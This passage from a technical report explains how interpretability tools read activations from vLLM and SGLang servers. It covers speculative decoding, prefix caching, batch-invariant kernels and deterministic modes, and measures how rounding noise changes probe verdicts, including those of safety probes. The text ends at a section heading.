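By default, DMI records everything and slows the model down if necessary. In its best-effort setting, it drops some requests under heavy load. One of the two built-in rules drops the newest requests first, to keep those likely to finish soon, so a dataset collected that way is not a random sample of the traffic. ProjectDMX's *DMI* page describes the software as a research preview, which so far supports the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 model families and requires users to disable vLLM's cache of compiled code.

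NNsight also has a vLLM backend, which lets researchers intervene during the forward pass, on the logits, and when the next token is chosen. It gathers tensor slices from the GPUs before the researcher's code runs, which removes one source of error. An experiment written for the Transformers version may still need changes, because vLLM modules can return different quantities than the Transformers modules do.

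Researchers can test one tool against another. The maintainers of IBM's *vLLM.hook* report that their plug-in's activations for all tokens are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's built-in feature. The two tools work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same labelling mistake, so this is useful evidence that both read the layer named in their labels. It is weaker evidence that vLLM computes the model as Transformers would, since both tools read from vLLM.

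Sometimes a tool returns a derived quantity whose name suggests something else. The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to middle-layer activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which token is most probable at each layer. To save memory, it keeps only the highest logits and converts those into probabilities that sum to one. If the kept tokens account for 20% of the full probability at some layer, every reported value is five times too high, and a token with a true probability of 0.08 is reported at 0.4. The ranking of the kept tokens within a layer is unaffected, but comparing confidence between layers could be badly misleading, because the inflation is greatest where the model is least certain.

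### What is in the returned file

vLLM's built-in feature writes a file in the safetensors format with two arrays. One contains the token numbers, and the other contains the activations, arranged by token, then layer, then coordinate. The layer numbers aren't among the contents, so the researcher has to keep the server's launch settings to know which slice is which. The token numbers are valuable because servers usually wrap a user's message in a chat template, and the twentieth row is rarely the twentieth word the user typed. vLLM writes the files in the background, and its loading function waits until a file is complete. A script that opens files directly, or an operator who switches off the file locks, risks reading a partial one.

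The activations keep the model's own number format, which for vLLM's extraction layer can be fp16, bf16 or fp32, so saving them loses nothing that the engine had in memory at that point. Converting bf16 activations to fp32 is exact, because every bf16 number is also an fp32 number, but converting them to fp16 can overflow. Reading bf16 data as fp16 without converting it is worse, because the same 16 bits then represent a different number. For example, 1.0 becomes 1.875. This mistake is more likely with raw bytes, because a safetensors file records its format and a normal loader will use it.

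vLLM-Lens sends its activations inside the response in base64, a text encoding that uses four characters for every three bytes. Without compression, the 268 MB of activations in Schmitt-Ulms's example would grow to some 358 MB. File size may tempt researchers to store activations in fewer bits. That adds a rounding error that neither the served run nor the reference run contained.

### Speculative decoding and rejected text

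The main model checks the draft model's proposed tokens by computing activations for all of them, including any that are later rejected, and its own probabilities at every position. A sampler then accepts the proposals in order until the first rejection, and replaces the rejected token with one chosen using the main model's probabilities. If the sampler accepts every proposal, it adds a bonus token chosen using the main model's last set of probabilities.

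When the model always picks its top-scoring token, the sampler accepts a proposal if it is the main model's top token too. When the model samples at random, the rule is subtler. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x, and p(x) the main model's. The sampler accepts a proposed x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

and after a rejection it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which is positive only for tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

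This reproduces the main model's distribution exactly. The chance that the draft model proposes x and the sampler accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The total chance of a rejection is what these terms leave over, and this turns out to equal the sum of max(0, p(y) − q(y)) over all tokens y. The replacement step therefore contributes exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)) for each x, and

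min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

For example, suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the main model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The sampler accepts a drafted A three times out of four, so A comes out with probability 0.6. It always accepts a drafted B and replaces each rejected A with B, so B comes out with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

AWS Neuron's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* states that the output distribution is identical to the main model's, and that the output is bit-exact when the model always takes the top token. The proof supports this only if p, the distribution the sampler reproduces, is the one the main model would have computed without a draft. On real hardware, the main model processes several tokens per pass instead of one, which can change the rounding and make p very slightly different. That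 difference can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. A bit-exact result requires kernels that give the same logits whether the model processes one token per pass or several.

Bookkeeping errors are the larger risk to correspondence. Suppose the confirmed text is "The museum opened", and the main model has yet to process "opened". The draft model proposes four tokens, "in the summer of". The main model accepts the first two and replaces "summer" with "spring".

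| Token the main model processes | Next token its logits check | Outcome | Where the activation belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened | in | Accepted | The answer |
| in | the | Accepted | The answer |
| the | summer | Rejected; "spring" replaces it | The answer |
| summer | of | Not used | Rejected text |
| of | (bonus token) | Not used | Rejected text |

The pass produces five activations and adds three tokens to the answer, "in the spring". Two of the activations belong to rejected text. The new word "spring" has no activation yet, and the main model will compute it in the next pass, at the position that "summer" occupied. The three valid activations match those from ordinary decoding, apart from rounding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the rejected tokens come later.

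A tool that stores activations by position and keeps only the first for each position will save the activation of "summer" under the label "spring". The two words are so similar that the error would be hard to detect from the values. A tool that appends every row will have two extra rows in the middle of the sequence, shifting everything after them. Trimming the end is enough when the scheduler has only run ahead, but here it would remove two valid rows and leave the extra ones in place. The tool has to check the sampler's decisions after each pass, or save each row's input token and compare it with the final text.

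Activations of rejected tokens are real activations of the main model, and someone who studies how a model processes text it wouldn't have written might want them. But if they aren't labelled, a misuse monitor that reacts to the highest probe score in an answer could, for example, raise an alarm over a token that the main model rejected and the user never saw.

### Cached prefixes and leftover steering

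Prefix caching creates the opposite problem, since tokens in the final text may have no new activations. Suppose a service has a 1,000-token system prompt and users ask 40-token questions. Once the first request has cached the system prompt, the second can reuse 62 whole blocks of 16 tokens, or 992 tokens, and the model processes only the remaining 48. A tool that hooks the forward pass gets 1,040 rows for the first request and 48 for the second.

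If the tool numbers the rows from the start, its label for the second user's first row is off by 992 positions. An average meant to cover the whole prompt covers little more than the question. These errors depend on what other users sent recently, so a script can pass every test on an idle server and fail on a busy one. Cache eviction can instead produce extra rows. When the engine recomputes an evicted request, it runs the same tokens through the model twice, and a tool that appends every row will store duplicates.

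vLLM's built-in feature should cope better, because it keeps the activations in the same kind of paged cache as the keys and values, and Schmitt-Ulms lists prefix caching among the benefits. A reused block can then bring its stored activations with it. The researcher would receive all 1,040 rows, 992 of them from an earlier request's pass. These are the right quantities apart from rounding, provided that nobody intervened in the earlier pass.

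Steering can make it unsafe to reuse cached keys and values between requests with the same prompt. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector after layer 20 of a 36-layer model while it processes a prompt. Layers 21 to 36 then compute keys and values from the altered residual stream, and the engine stores them. If the engine identifies cached blocks by their text alone, a later unsteered request with the same prompt will reuse them, so the supposed baseline will be partly steered. If the unsteered request runs first, the steered request reuses clean entries for most of the prompt, and the steering reaches only the tokens that the model still has to process.

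Either way, the two runs become more alike and the measured effect will tend to shrink. If steering really raises a score from 0.3 to 0.9, but the contaminated baseline gives 0.6, the researcher reports half the true effect. This risk is inferred from how caching works, not from a documented failure, but ordinary experiments meet the conditions for it. Researchers typically run the same prompt at many steering strengths. vLLM Hook lets users change the strength with each request, and vLLM-Lens can process steered and unsteered requests in the same batch.

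Reusing cached keys and values within a single steered answer is harmless, because the altered keys and values are part of the intervention. Only reuse between requests needs to be prevented, and the simplest way is to turn prefix caching off for the experiment. An operator who can't do that on a shared server would have to include the steering vector, its strength and its layer in each cached block's identity, so that a request reuses only blocks computed under the same intervention. Activation patching needs the same precaution, since a patched activation also alters the keys and values of every later layer.

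## Batch-dependent rounding and deterministic serving modes

A tool can read the right tensor and still return slightly different numbers each time, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the other requests in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels avoid this. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which is about having AI agents write such kernels, gives a precise definition. Let K be a kernel, x one input (such as a token's vector), and B and B′ any two batches that contain x, at positions i and i′. K is batch-invariant if

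K(B)[i] = K(B′)[i′], bit for bit.

The batches may differ in size, in their other contents, and in the position of x. According to Thinking Machines, most matrix-multiplication libraries give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, but that result can change with the batch size.

### How the batch changes a sum

Suppose a GPU core keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so its total is 100. If two cores share the work, one adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8, and their combined total of 100.8 rounds to 101. The same inputs can therefore give different answers depending on whether the kernel splits the sum.

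Kernels decide whether to split a sum largely by how many rows they have to process, where each row is one token's vector. The simplest case is RMSNorm, the normalization that most current models use:

RMSNorm(x) = w · x / √(mean(x²))

Computing the mean requires summing all the coordinates of x. A fast kernel may split this sum in a batch of four rows but not in a batch of 200 or 2,000, so the same token can get a different mean.

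In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles, and each core computes all the sums in one tile. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output. Cutting it into 128 by 128 tiles yields only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the library may also split each sum, a technique called split-K. The batch size also affects which hardware instruction is fastest. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, and a smaller one may add the products in a different order.

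Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying 2,048 rows by a matrix, and then multiplying only the first row by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, although they would be identical in exact arithmetic. The example exaggerates the problem because the inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and thousands of products as large as a million nearly cancelled.

Attention is harder to keep invariant because it also sums over the earlier tokens. During decode, each request has only one new token, so there is little work to divide among the GPU's cores unless the kernel splits the stored keys and values. With 1,000 stored tokens and four splits, each core handles 250 tokens. The kernel normally uses enough splits to fill the GPU, so the number depends on how many other requests are running.

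Rounding also depends on how the engine divides up a prompt. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. A fresh run over all 128 tokens needs four blocks, with different boundaries. Chunked prefill and prefix caching can therefore change the rounding even on a server with no other users.

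Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the engine switches between kernels according to the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) lists several such choices in vLLM and SGLang. FlashAttention-3 sets its tile width and number of splits from the batch. The kernel for mixture-of-experts layers looks up its settings by the number of tokens in the batch, and the all-reduce between GPUs picks its algorithm by the number of bytes to send. The source code doesn't show which choices give identical results. In one of the paper's measurements, two tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities, whereas 18 settings of the mixture-of-experts kernel agreed bit for bit.

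Changing the order of addition makes only a tiny difference at first. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the GPU instructions and found that most kernels add in fp32, then round to 16 bits when they write the result to memory. This rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally, though, two nearly equal fp32 results lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between neighbouring bf16 values and round to values as much as 0.8% apart.

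A rough calculation shows why batch-dependent rounding is hard to avoid. Near 1, bf16 values are 0.0078 apart, so two results that differ by a millionth will round differently about once in 7,800 cases. A vector of 4,096 coordinates then has about an even chance of containing a changed coordinate after one operation. A model performs several such operations in each of dozens of layers, and once one coordinate changes, every later layer receives a different input.

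### Server load as the main cause

Thinking Machines attributes differences between repeated inference runs to varying server load rather than to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. When the company repeated one bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time, even though many cores were working at once.

To test how much batching affects generated text, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B. Always selecting the top-scoring token, the model generated 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while eight gave "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

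With the default kernels, activations from any two of these runs are comparable, apart from rounding, only until their texts diverge.

Xin and colleagues varied the load by serving the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with eight requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. In SGLang's default mode, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on only 33 and 16 problems, and each model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who checked only the benchmark score would therefore miss that load had changed more than half of the Qwen model's texts.

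### Why some tests find no batch effect

A series of experiments from December 2025 seems to contradict this. The experiments compared outputs and activations across dozens of inference setups, and repeating a setup nearly always gave the same bits. Changing the batch size during prefill made no difference, nor did running several streams of GPU work at once or placing successive layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). Switching the attention algorithm or the quantization method changed the numbers enough to be recognizable even on another type of GPU. Changing only the order of addition, as batching or tensor parallelism can, had an effect too small to distinguish from the differences between GPU types.

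Khatri, by contrast, found that batch size moved bf16 activations by about 1% in forward passes over whole inputs, the same kind of computation as prefill. The mechanism described above is consistent with both results. A prompt of 2,000 tokens supplies 2,000 rows, enough for a kernel to give each core whole sums, so its method need not change when requests are added. Khatri's inputs were 128 tokens long, so batches of 4 to 16 contained 512 to 2,048 rows, a range in which a library may well switch methods. The switching point also depends on the GPU, because one with more cores needs more tiles to fill it.

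This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require a log of the kernels that ran in each experiment. If it is right, a finding that prefill doesn't depend on batch size applies only to the combination of kernel, GPU and prompt length tested, and is weak evidence about decode, where a batch can grow from a single row to hundreds.

### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order

The simplest remedy is to use kernels that compute the same way at every batch size. In the kernels from Thinking Machines, matrix multiplication uses the same configuration for all batch sizes, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS. RMSNorm can avoid splitting rows at any batch size. This is inefficient for small batches, but those finish quickly.

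Attention has to be split to run fast, so Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split rather than the number of splits. With a split size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens has three splits of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is running. The engine also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel processes 128 tokens in four blocks whether or not 80 of them came from the cache.

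The scheduler must also divide prompts at the same boundaries. LMSYS gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and splits of 2,048. By default, SGLang fills the step with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into a split. A first prompt of a different length would move the cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the remaining 144 places empty.

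More elaborate designs recover some of the lost speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes two attention kernels for decode. One processes each sequence on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to occupy the GPU. When the last group of sequences would leave cores idle, the other kernel spreads each sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order, so the two kernels' results agree bit for bit. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix-multiplication library and mostly gave up split-K. By its own assessment, the attention method adds negligible overhead. DeepSeek made these changes so that training and inference would agree exactly.

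Detent keeps the engine's fast kernels and fixes only the choice between them. Xin and colleagues express the selection rules as a program, then search for the smallest set of values to replace with constants so that the batch no longer influences the choice. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, replacing three of the program's 8,076 values is enough.

The batch can still affect activations even when the order of addition is fixed. Some engines convert activations to 8-bit numbers using a single scale for the whole batch, set by the batch's largest value. An unusually large activation from one user's request then makes rounding coarser for every request in the batch. Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant 8-bit serving needs either a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance.

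### What the deterministic modes achieve

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in bf16 on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They compared complete vectors of logits, and counted a pair as a match only if every bit agreed. The tests varied how an engine computes a result while keeping the text the same:

- For the batch test, they ran 32 prompts of 17 to 8,193 tokens alone and in batches of two, four and eight.
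- For chunking, they processed 18 prompts in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens and compared the result with an undivided run.
- For prefill against decode, they generated 128 tokens after each of three prompts, then fed the finished text back through prefill and compared the logits at every position.
- For prefix reuse, they compared a fresh run with one that took part of the prompt from the cache.

| Model | Engine and mode | Attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
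|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | vLLM default | FlashAttention-3 | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama | vLLM invariant | FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama | vLLM invariant | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama | SGLang default | FlashAttention-3 | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| Llama | SGLang deterministic | FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama | SGLang deterministic | Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
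| Gemma | vLLM default | FlashAttention-3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma | vLLM invariant | FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma | vLLM invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma | SGLang default | FlashAttention-3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma | SGLang deterministic | FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma | SGLang deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, vLLM's invariant mode passed all four tests with either attention kernel, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with FlashAttention-3. On Gemma, no production mode fully passed any of the tests. Vosti, the engine that Qin's team built, matched every pair on both models.

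Interpretability researchers often save a generated answer and later run the finished text through the model in one pass to collect activations. The comparison between prefill and decode matters most here, because the original answer came from decode and the later pass is a prefill. With Llama in default vLLM, only 53 of 384 decode and prefill pairs had identical logits, so the second pass usually doesn't reproduce the original numbers exactly. In vLLM's invariant mode, every pair matched. With Gemma and FlashAttention-3, that mode matched only 5 of 384 pairs, no better than the default.

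Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to specific design choices. Many of Gemma's layers use local attention, in which a token attends only to a limited window of recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention-3 applies this window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and applying it also changes the tiling. A long request from one user can therefore change the rounding for another user's short request. SGLang's kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, use different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains how that mode could pass every batch test on Llama but match only 3 of 384 pairs here.

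Exact equality was rare in this setting, with five matches out of 384, but the differences were not necessarily large. A pair counted as a mismatch if even one bit differed across more than 100,000 logits. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer mismatches, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen near the points where engines change their behaviour.

Other tests of the same modes gave better results because they varied fewer conditions. LMSYS ran prompts 50 times under changing conditions on Qwen3-8B and got up to 18 distinct outputs in SGLang's default mode, but always one in deterministic mode, even with the Triton kernels. Those tests compared outputs and did not compare decode with prefill. Xin and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the first 16 output tokens while changing the other requests, the position in the batch and the amount of cached text. Both engines'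 deterministic modes passed on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, neither of which uses local attention, with each model spread over four GPUs.

For random sampling, SGLang lets each request have its own seed for the random numbers used to choose tokens. In Xin's tests, seeded answers were reproducible when every request in the batch sampled in the same way. When one other request always took its top token, or sampled only from its most probable tokens, the seeded answers changed in all 20 cases. A researcher who needs the same text again is safer using top-token decoding or saving the answer.

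### From logits to activations

A mismatch in the logits doesn't show where the computation first differed. If it differed only in the last matrix multiplication, the residual stream at layer 18 would be unaffected. But the causes Qin and colleagues identified are in attention, and Gemma has local-attention layers throughout the model, so activations from early and middle layers are likely to vary too.

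A match is stronger evidence because every logit depends on all the coordinates of the final residual stream, so a difference at layer 18 would have to disappear before it reached any logit. Rounding can hide a small difference in one comparison, but it is very unlikely to do so in all 384.

The batch and chunking tests compared logits only at the last token of the prompt, so they cannot detect variation in some activations. Earlier tokens affect those logits through their keys and values, which each layer computes from its input. The final layer's output at an earlier token isn't used to compute any keys or values, so it could vary without changing the compared logits.

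The proof for Vosti covers more than the definition requires. To show that cached text is safe to reuse, Qin's team proved that the stored keys and values at every layer are bit-for-bit equal to those of a fresh run. Because these internal values are computed directly from the residual stream, the guarantee is close to what an interpretability researcher needs. The production modes have no such proof. Their test results apply only to the code path that ran, and an extraction tool changes that path if it switches the engine to eager mode or interrupts a fused kernel.

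A deterministic rerun also doesn't recover the activations from an earlier request served in default mode. The deterministic mode uses different kernels, which round differently, so it produces new activations that anyone with the same setup can reproduce. Researchers can use these to establish what the model computes on a given text, but they may not be able to tell why a monitor flagged the original request if its score was close to the threshold.

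### What determinism costs

| Measured by | Setup | Time relative to the default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 256 requests | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models, four GPUs, simulated traffic | 1.59 to 6.34 times per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times per token |

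Thinking Machines' figure is for its improved attention kernel. The job took 42 seconds with that kernel instead of 26, and 55 with the first version. The much larger ratios from Xin's team partly reflect congestion. When requests arrive faster than a slow engine can finish them, the queue keeps growing and every answer takes longer. When the team reduced the traffic to what each engine could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent in the two cases it reports.

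Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default mode, which suggests that most of the slowdown in deterministic modes comes from conservative kernels rather than from determinism itself. Operators must tune Detent to the expected traffic to get this speed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents when tuned for short chats as when tuned for those documents. Its determinism guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the settings or the number of GPUs. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's invariant mode but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

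A researcher with a private server and a fixed set of prompts can usually accept a run that takes 50% longer. On a shared server, the slowdown also affects other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch in which one new request needs determinism, so the engine has to run the entire batch on slower kernels, and throughput falls by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order for the requests that need determinism, and discards any that differ. This makes the text reproducible, but an interpretability tool would have to take its activations from the recomputation, since those from the fast pass still depend on the batch.

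### Differences across hardware

A deterministic mode fixes the order of addition on one type of machine. Another type of GPU may use different instructions and divide up sums differently, so the same software can return different bits there.

Zhu and colleagues ran five open-weight models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. They compared each model's answers with its answers in an fp32 run on the H100. Averaged over the three GPUs, Qwen3-8B's answers differed from this reference on 9.7% of the problems in bf16, 4.9% in fp16 and 0.01% in fp32. Llama-3.1-8B's answers differed on 16.5% in bf16. These figures measure disagreement with the fp32 run, not between GPUs. Two GPUs that each differ from the reference on 9.7% of problems could disagree with each other on up to 19.4%, or on far fewer if their answers tend to change in the same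 way.

This work is unusual in also measuring an activation, the normalized residual stream after the last layer. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error there was 0.0016 in bf16 and 0.000069 in fp16. Each format's error was similar on all three GPUs. In Qwen3-14B, the error grew roughly exponentially with depth. Each layer adds new rounding error to the error from earlier layers and from the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. Middle layers should therefore have less absolute error than the last one, but the relative error may grow more slowly with depth because residual stream vectors also tend to get longer.

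Zhu's team attributes nearly all of this error to rounding between kernels. To test this, they ran a model in fp32 and rounded the values at each of those points. Fewer answers changed as they kept more bits, and the changes nearly stopped well before full fp32 precision. Machines may therefore not need to agree exactly if each keeps enough bits.

Full fp32 is too slow for most services. On an A100, it raised the time per token of Qwen3-14B from 108 to 1,332 milliseconds. Zhu's method, HEAL, represents the important values as pairs of 16-bit numbers. It reduced changed answers to 0.07% for that model and took 236 milliseconds per token. A lighter version keeps the residual stream in fp32 and does most matrix multiplications in fp16. It reduced changed answers from 8.0% to 1.4% and took 121 milliseconds per token, about 11% more than bf16. This version is attractive for interpretability because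 researchers read the residual stream most often.

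## How much rounding differences change probe results

A probe reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to a single score, so a rounding difference may not affect the probe's answer. Khatri tested how often rounding differences leave the answer unchanged in three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model on the same texts at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in fp32, bf16 and fp16, then generated 20 tokens, always choosing the top-scoring one. Khatri saved the residual stream at four depths (after the third layer, and 50%, 75% and 100% through the model) and at four positions (the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20).

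Khatri trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film-review sentences, and spam from ordinary text messages. There was a separate probe for every combination of model, task, depth, position, number format and probe type. The three probe types were logistic regression and neural networks with one or three hidden layers. This gave 864 probes, of which 768 remained after Khatri discarded Gemma's fp16 runs, whose activations had overflowed. Khatri trained each probe on activations at batch size 4, then applied it unchanged to test activations from the other configurations.

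### Size and shape of the noise

Changing only the batch size in bf16 moved the last prompt token's activation by a median relative distance of about 0.01. The same change in fp16 moved it about an eighth as far.

| Model | Batch size changed, bf16 | Batch size changed, fp16 | Batch size changed, fp32 | fp32 against bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0085 |
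| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0049 | (overflow) | 0.0000005 | 0.0044 |

In the last column, only Gemma's figure isolates the number format, because the fp32 runs of the other two models needed a different GPU.

The factor of eight comes from fp16 having three more mantissa bits than bf16, which makes its steps 2³ = 8 times finer. Khatri also counted how many steps a typical coordinate moved when the batch size changed. For Llama and Qwen, the median was three steps in both formats, so the errors differed only because of the step size.

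In all 224 comparisons outside fp32, the runs at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were about equally far from one another, so the noise does not drift consistently as batches grow. With a consistent drift, the changes from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16 would add up, and the runs at 4 and 16 would be the furthest apart. The roughly equal distances are consistent with independent rounding errors at each batch size.

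If two bf16 runs had independent errors around the fp32 value, the distance between them would be √2, or about 1.4, times their distance from the fp32 run. The ratios in the table are between 1.1 and 1.3, so the two runs probably share some of their error. The distance between a bf16 server and an fp32 reference run is therefore likely to be only slightly smaller than the distance between two bf16 runs.

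Khatri found that noise grew little with depth. Deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third. Zhu and colleagues found roughly exponential growth, but the two results are compatible because they measured absolute error and Khatri measured relative distance.

### Probes that read the prompt

Both runs have read identical text at the last prompt token, so only rounding can change the probe's verdict there. In 1,392 tests of a probe in a new configuration, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, a net change of five of the 1,066 test sentences. Accuracy didn't change in 74% of the tests, and 0.076% of individual verdicts flipped (about one in 1,300).

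That average includes pairs of fp32 runs, in which changing the batch size flipped no verdicts. When only the batch size changed in bf16, 0.14% of verdicts flipped, which is a more relevant figure for a bf16 server under varying load.

These rates allow a rough check of Khatri's argument about margins. If examples are about equally dense everywhere near the decision boundary, the number that noise can push across it is proportional to the size of the noise, so fp16 should produce an eighth as many flips as bf16. The measured rates were 0.018% for fp16 and 0.143% for bf16, almost exactly that ratio. The match is this close partly by luck, since the fp16 rate represents only about six flips among about 34,000 verdicts.

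The same batch-size changes in bf16 altered the model's first generated token in 2.1% of examples, 15 times the probes' flip rate.

### Probes that read generated text

Suppose two candidate words have logits of 12.03 and 12.01, and rounding can move each by 0.05. One run may output "funny" where another outputs "charming". Each run then continues from its own word, so a probe applied at token 20 may be applied to a different sentence in each run.

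Runs that differed only in batch size had different tokens at position 20 in 25% of examples in bf16 and 3.6% in fp16. In fp32, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model diverged at any recorded position. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. For example, Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman all agreed well past token 20. Khatri fed the models sentences and messages without a chat template, which probably gave many continuations nearly equal scores.

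Khatri then ran each probe on the activations from both runs for the same examples and counted how many verdicts differed between runs. The table separates examples by whether the two runs had the same tokens at all four recorded positions.

| Token the probe reads | Flips, all examples | Flips, matching text | Flips, diverged text | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
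| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At token 20, about 96% of the flips came from the fifth of examples whose text had diverged. Where the text matched, the flip rate was low and hardly changed as the answer got longer. Even that rate may overstate the effect of rounding, because Khatri saved tokens at only four positions, so two runs could produce different words at token 12, agree again at token 20, and count as matching.

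The flip rate for diverged text more than triples between tokens 5 and 20, mainly because only a third of these examples have diverged by token 5. If nearly all the flips at token 5 come from that third, about 11% of its verdicts flipped, close to the rate at token 20. Different text therefore seems to have much the same effect early and late. The number format mostly determines how often the text changes. When only the batch size changed, 3.6% of all verdicts at token 20 flipped in bf16 and 0.63% in fp16, but the rates for diverged text alone were similar, at 13% and 16%.

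In this experiment, every flip is an inconsistency, because the correct verdict depends only on the prompt, which both runs share. But a probe that judges the model's response should give different verdicts if one run produces dangerous instructions and the other a refusal.

### Flips that accuracy hides

Accuracy can stay the same while many classifications change. Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 messages and gets 900 right. At another batch size, it gets 14 of those 900 wrong but also gets 14 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but 28 classifications have changed. With two classes, each change either creates a mistake or corrects one, so accuracy reflects only the net change in mistakes.

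Khatri's flips nearly cancelled in this way at token 20, where 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The flip rate was nine times the average change in accuracy at that token, and about twice the change at the prompt. A benchmark score could therefore be enough for an operator who only wants to know how many spam messages get through, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular message would get the same verdict again.

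Aggregate metrics that depend on how the probes rank examples also changed little. AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of positives the probes caught changed by at most 0.34 points.

### How far the results extend

Khatri used research software and small, fixed batches, so the noise on a live server could be larger. All three models are dense (no expert routing) and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The answers were only 20 tokens long, whereas many real answers run to hundreds or thousands, which gives the text more chances to diverge. Khatri measured flip rates only at the final layer and only with probes trained on fp32 activations.

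The tasks were easy, at least for spam, where most probes classified more than 97% of messages correctly at the prompt. Safety tasks can be harder. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), Khatri and two co-authors trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's final layer to detect harmful content. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are harmful with the share of harmful examples flagged, was 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. Lower scores suggest that more examples lie near the probe's decision boundary, though they can also come from errors far from the boundary or from unreliable labels.

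The evidence also lacks independent confirmation. Khatri, the study's only author, works at a company called Wrynx. A complete rerun of the probe experiments gave identical results, but it used the same stored activations, so it tested how the probes were trained and evaluated, not the noise measurements. According to Khatri, an earlier paper with Dun Li Chan reproduced safety probes across several model families and also found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged.

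### Readouts with thinner margins

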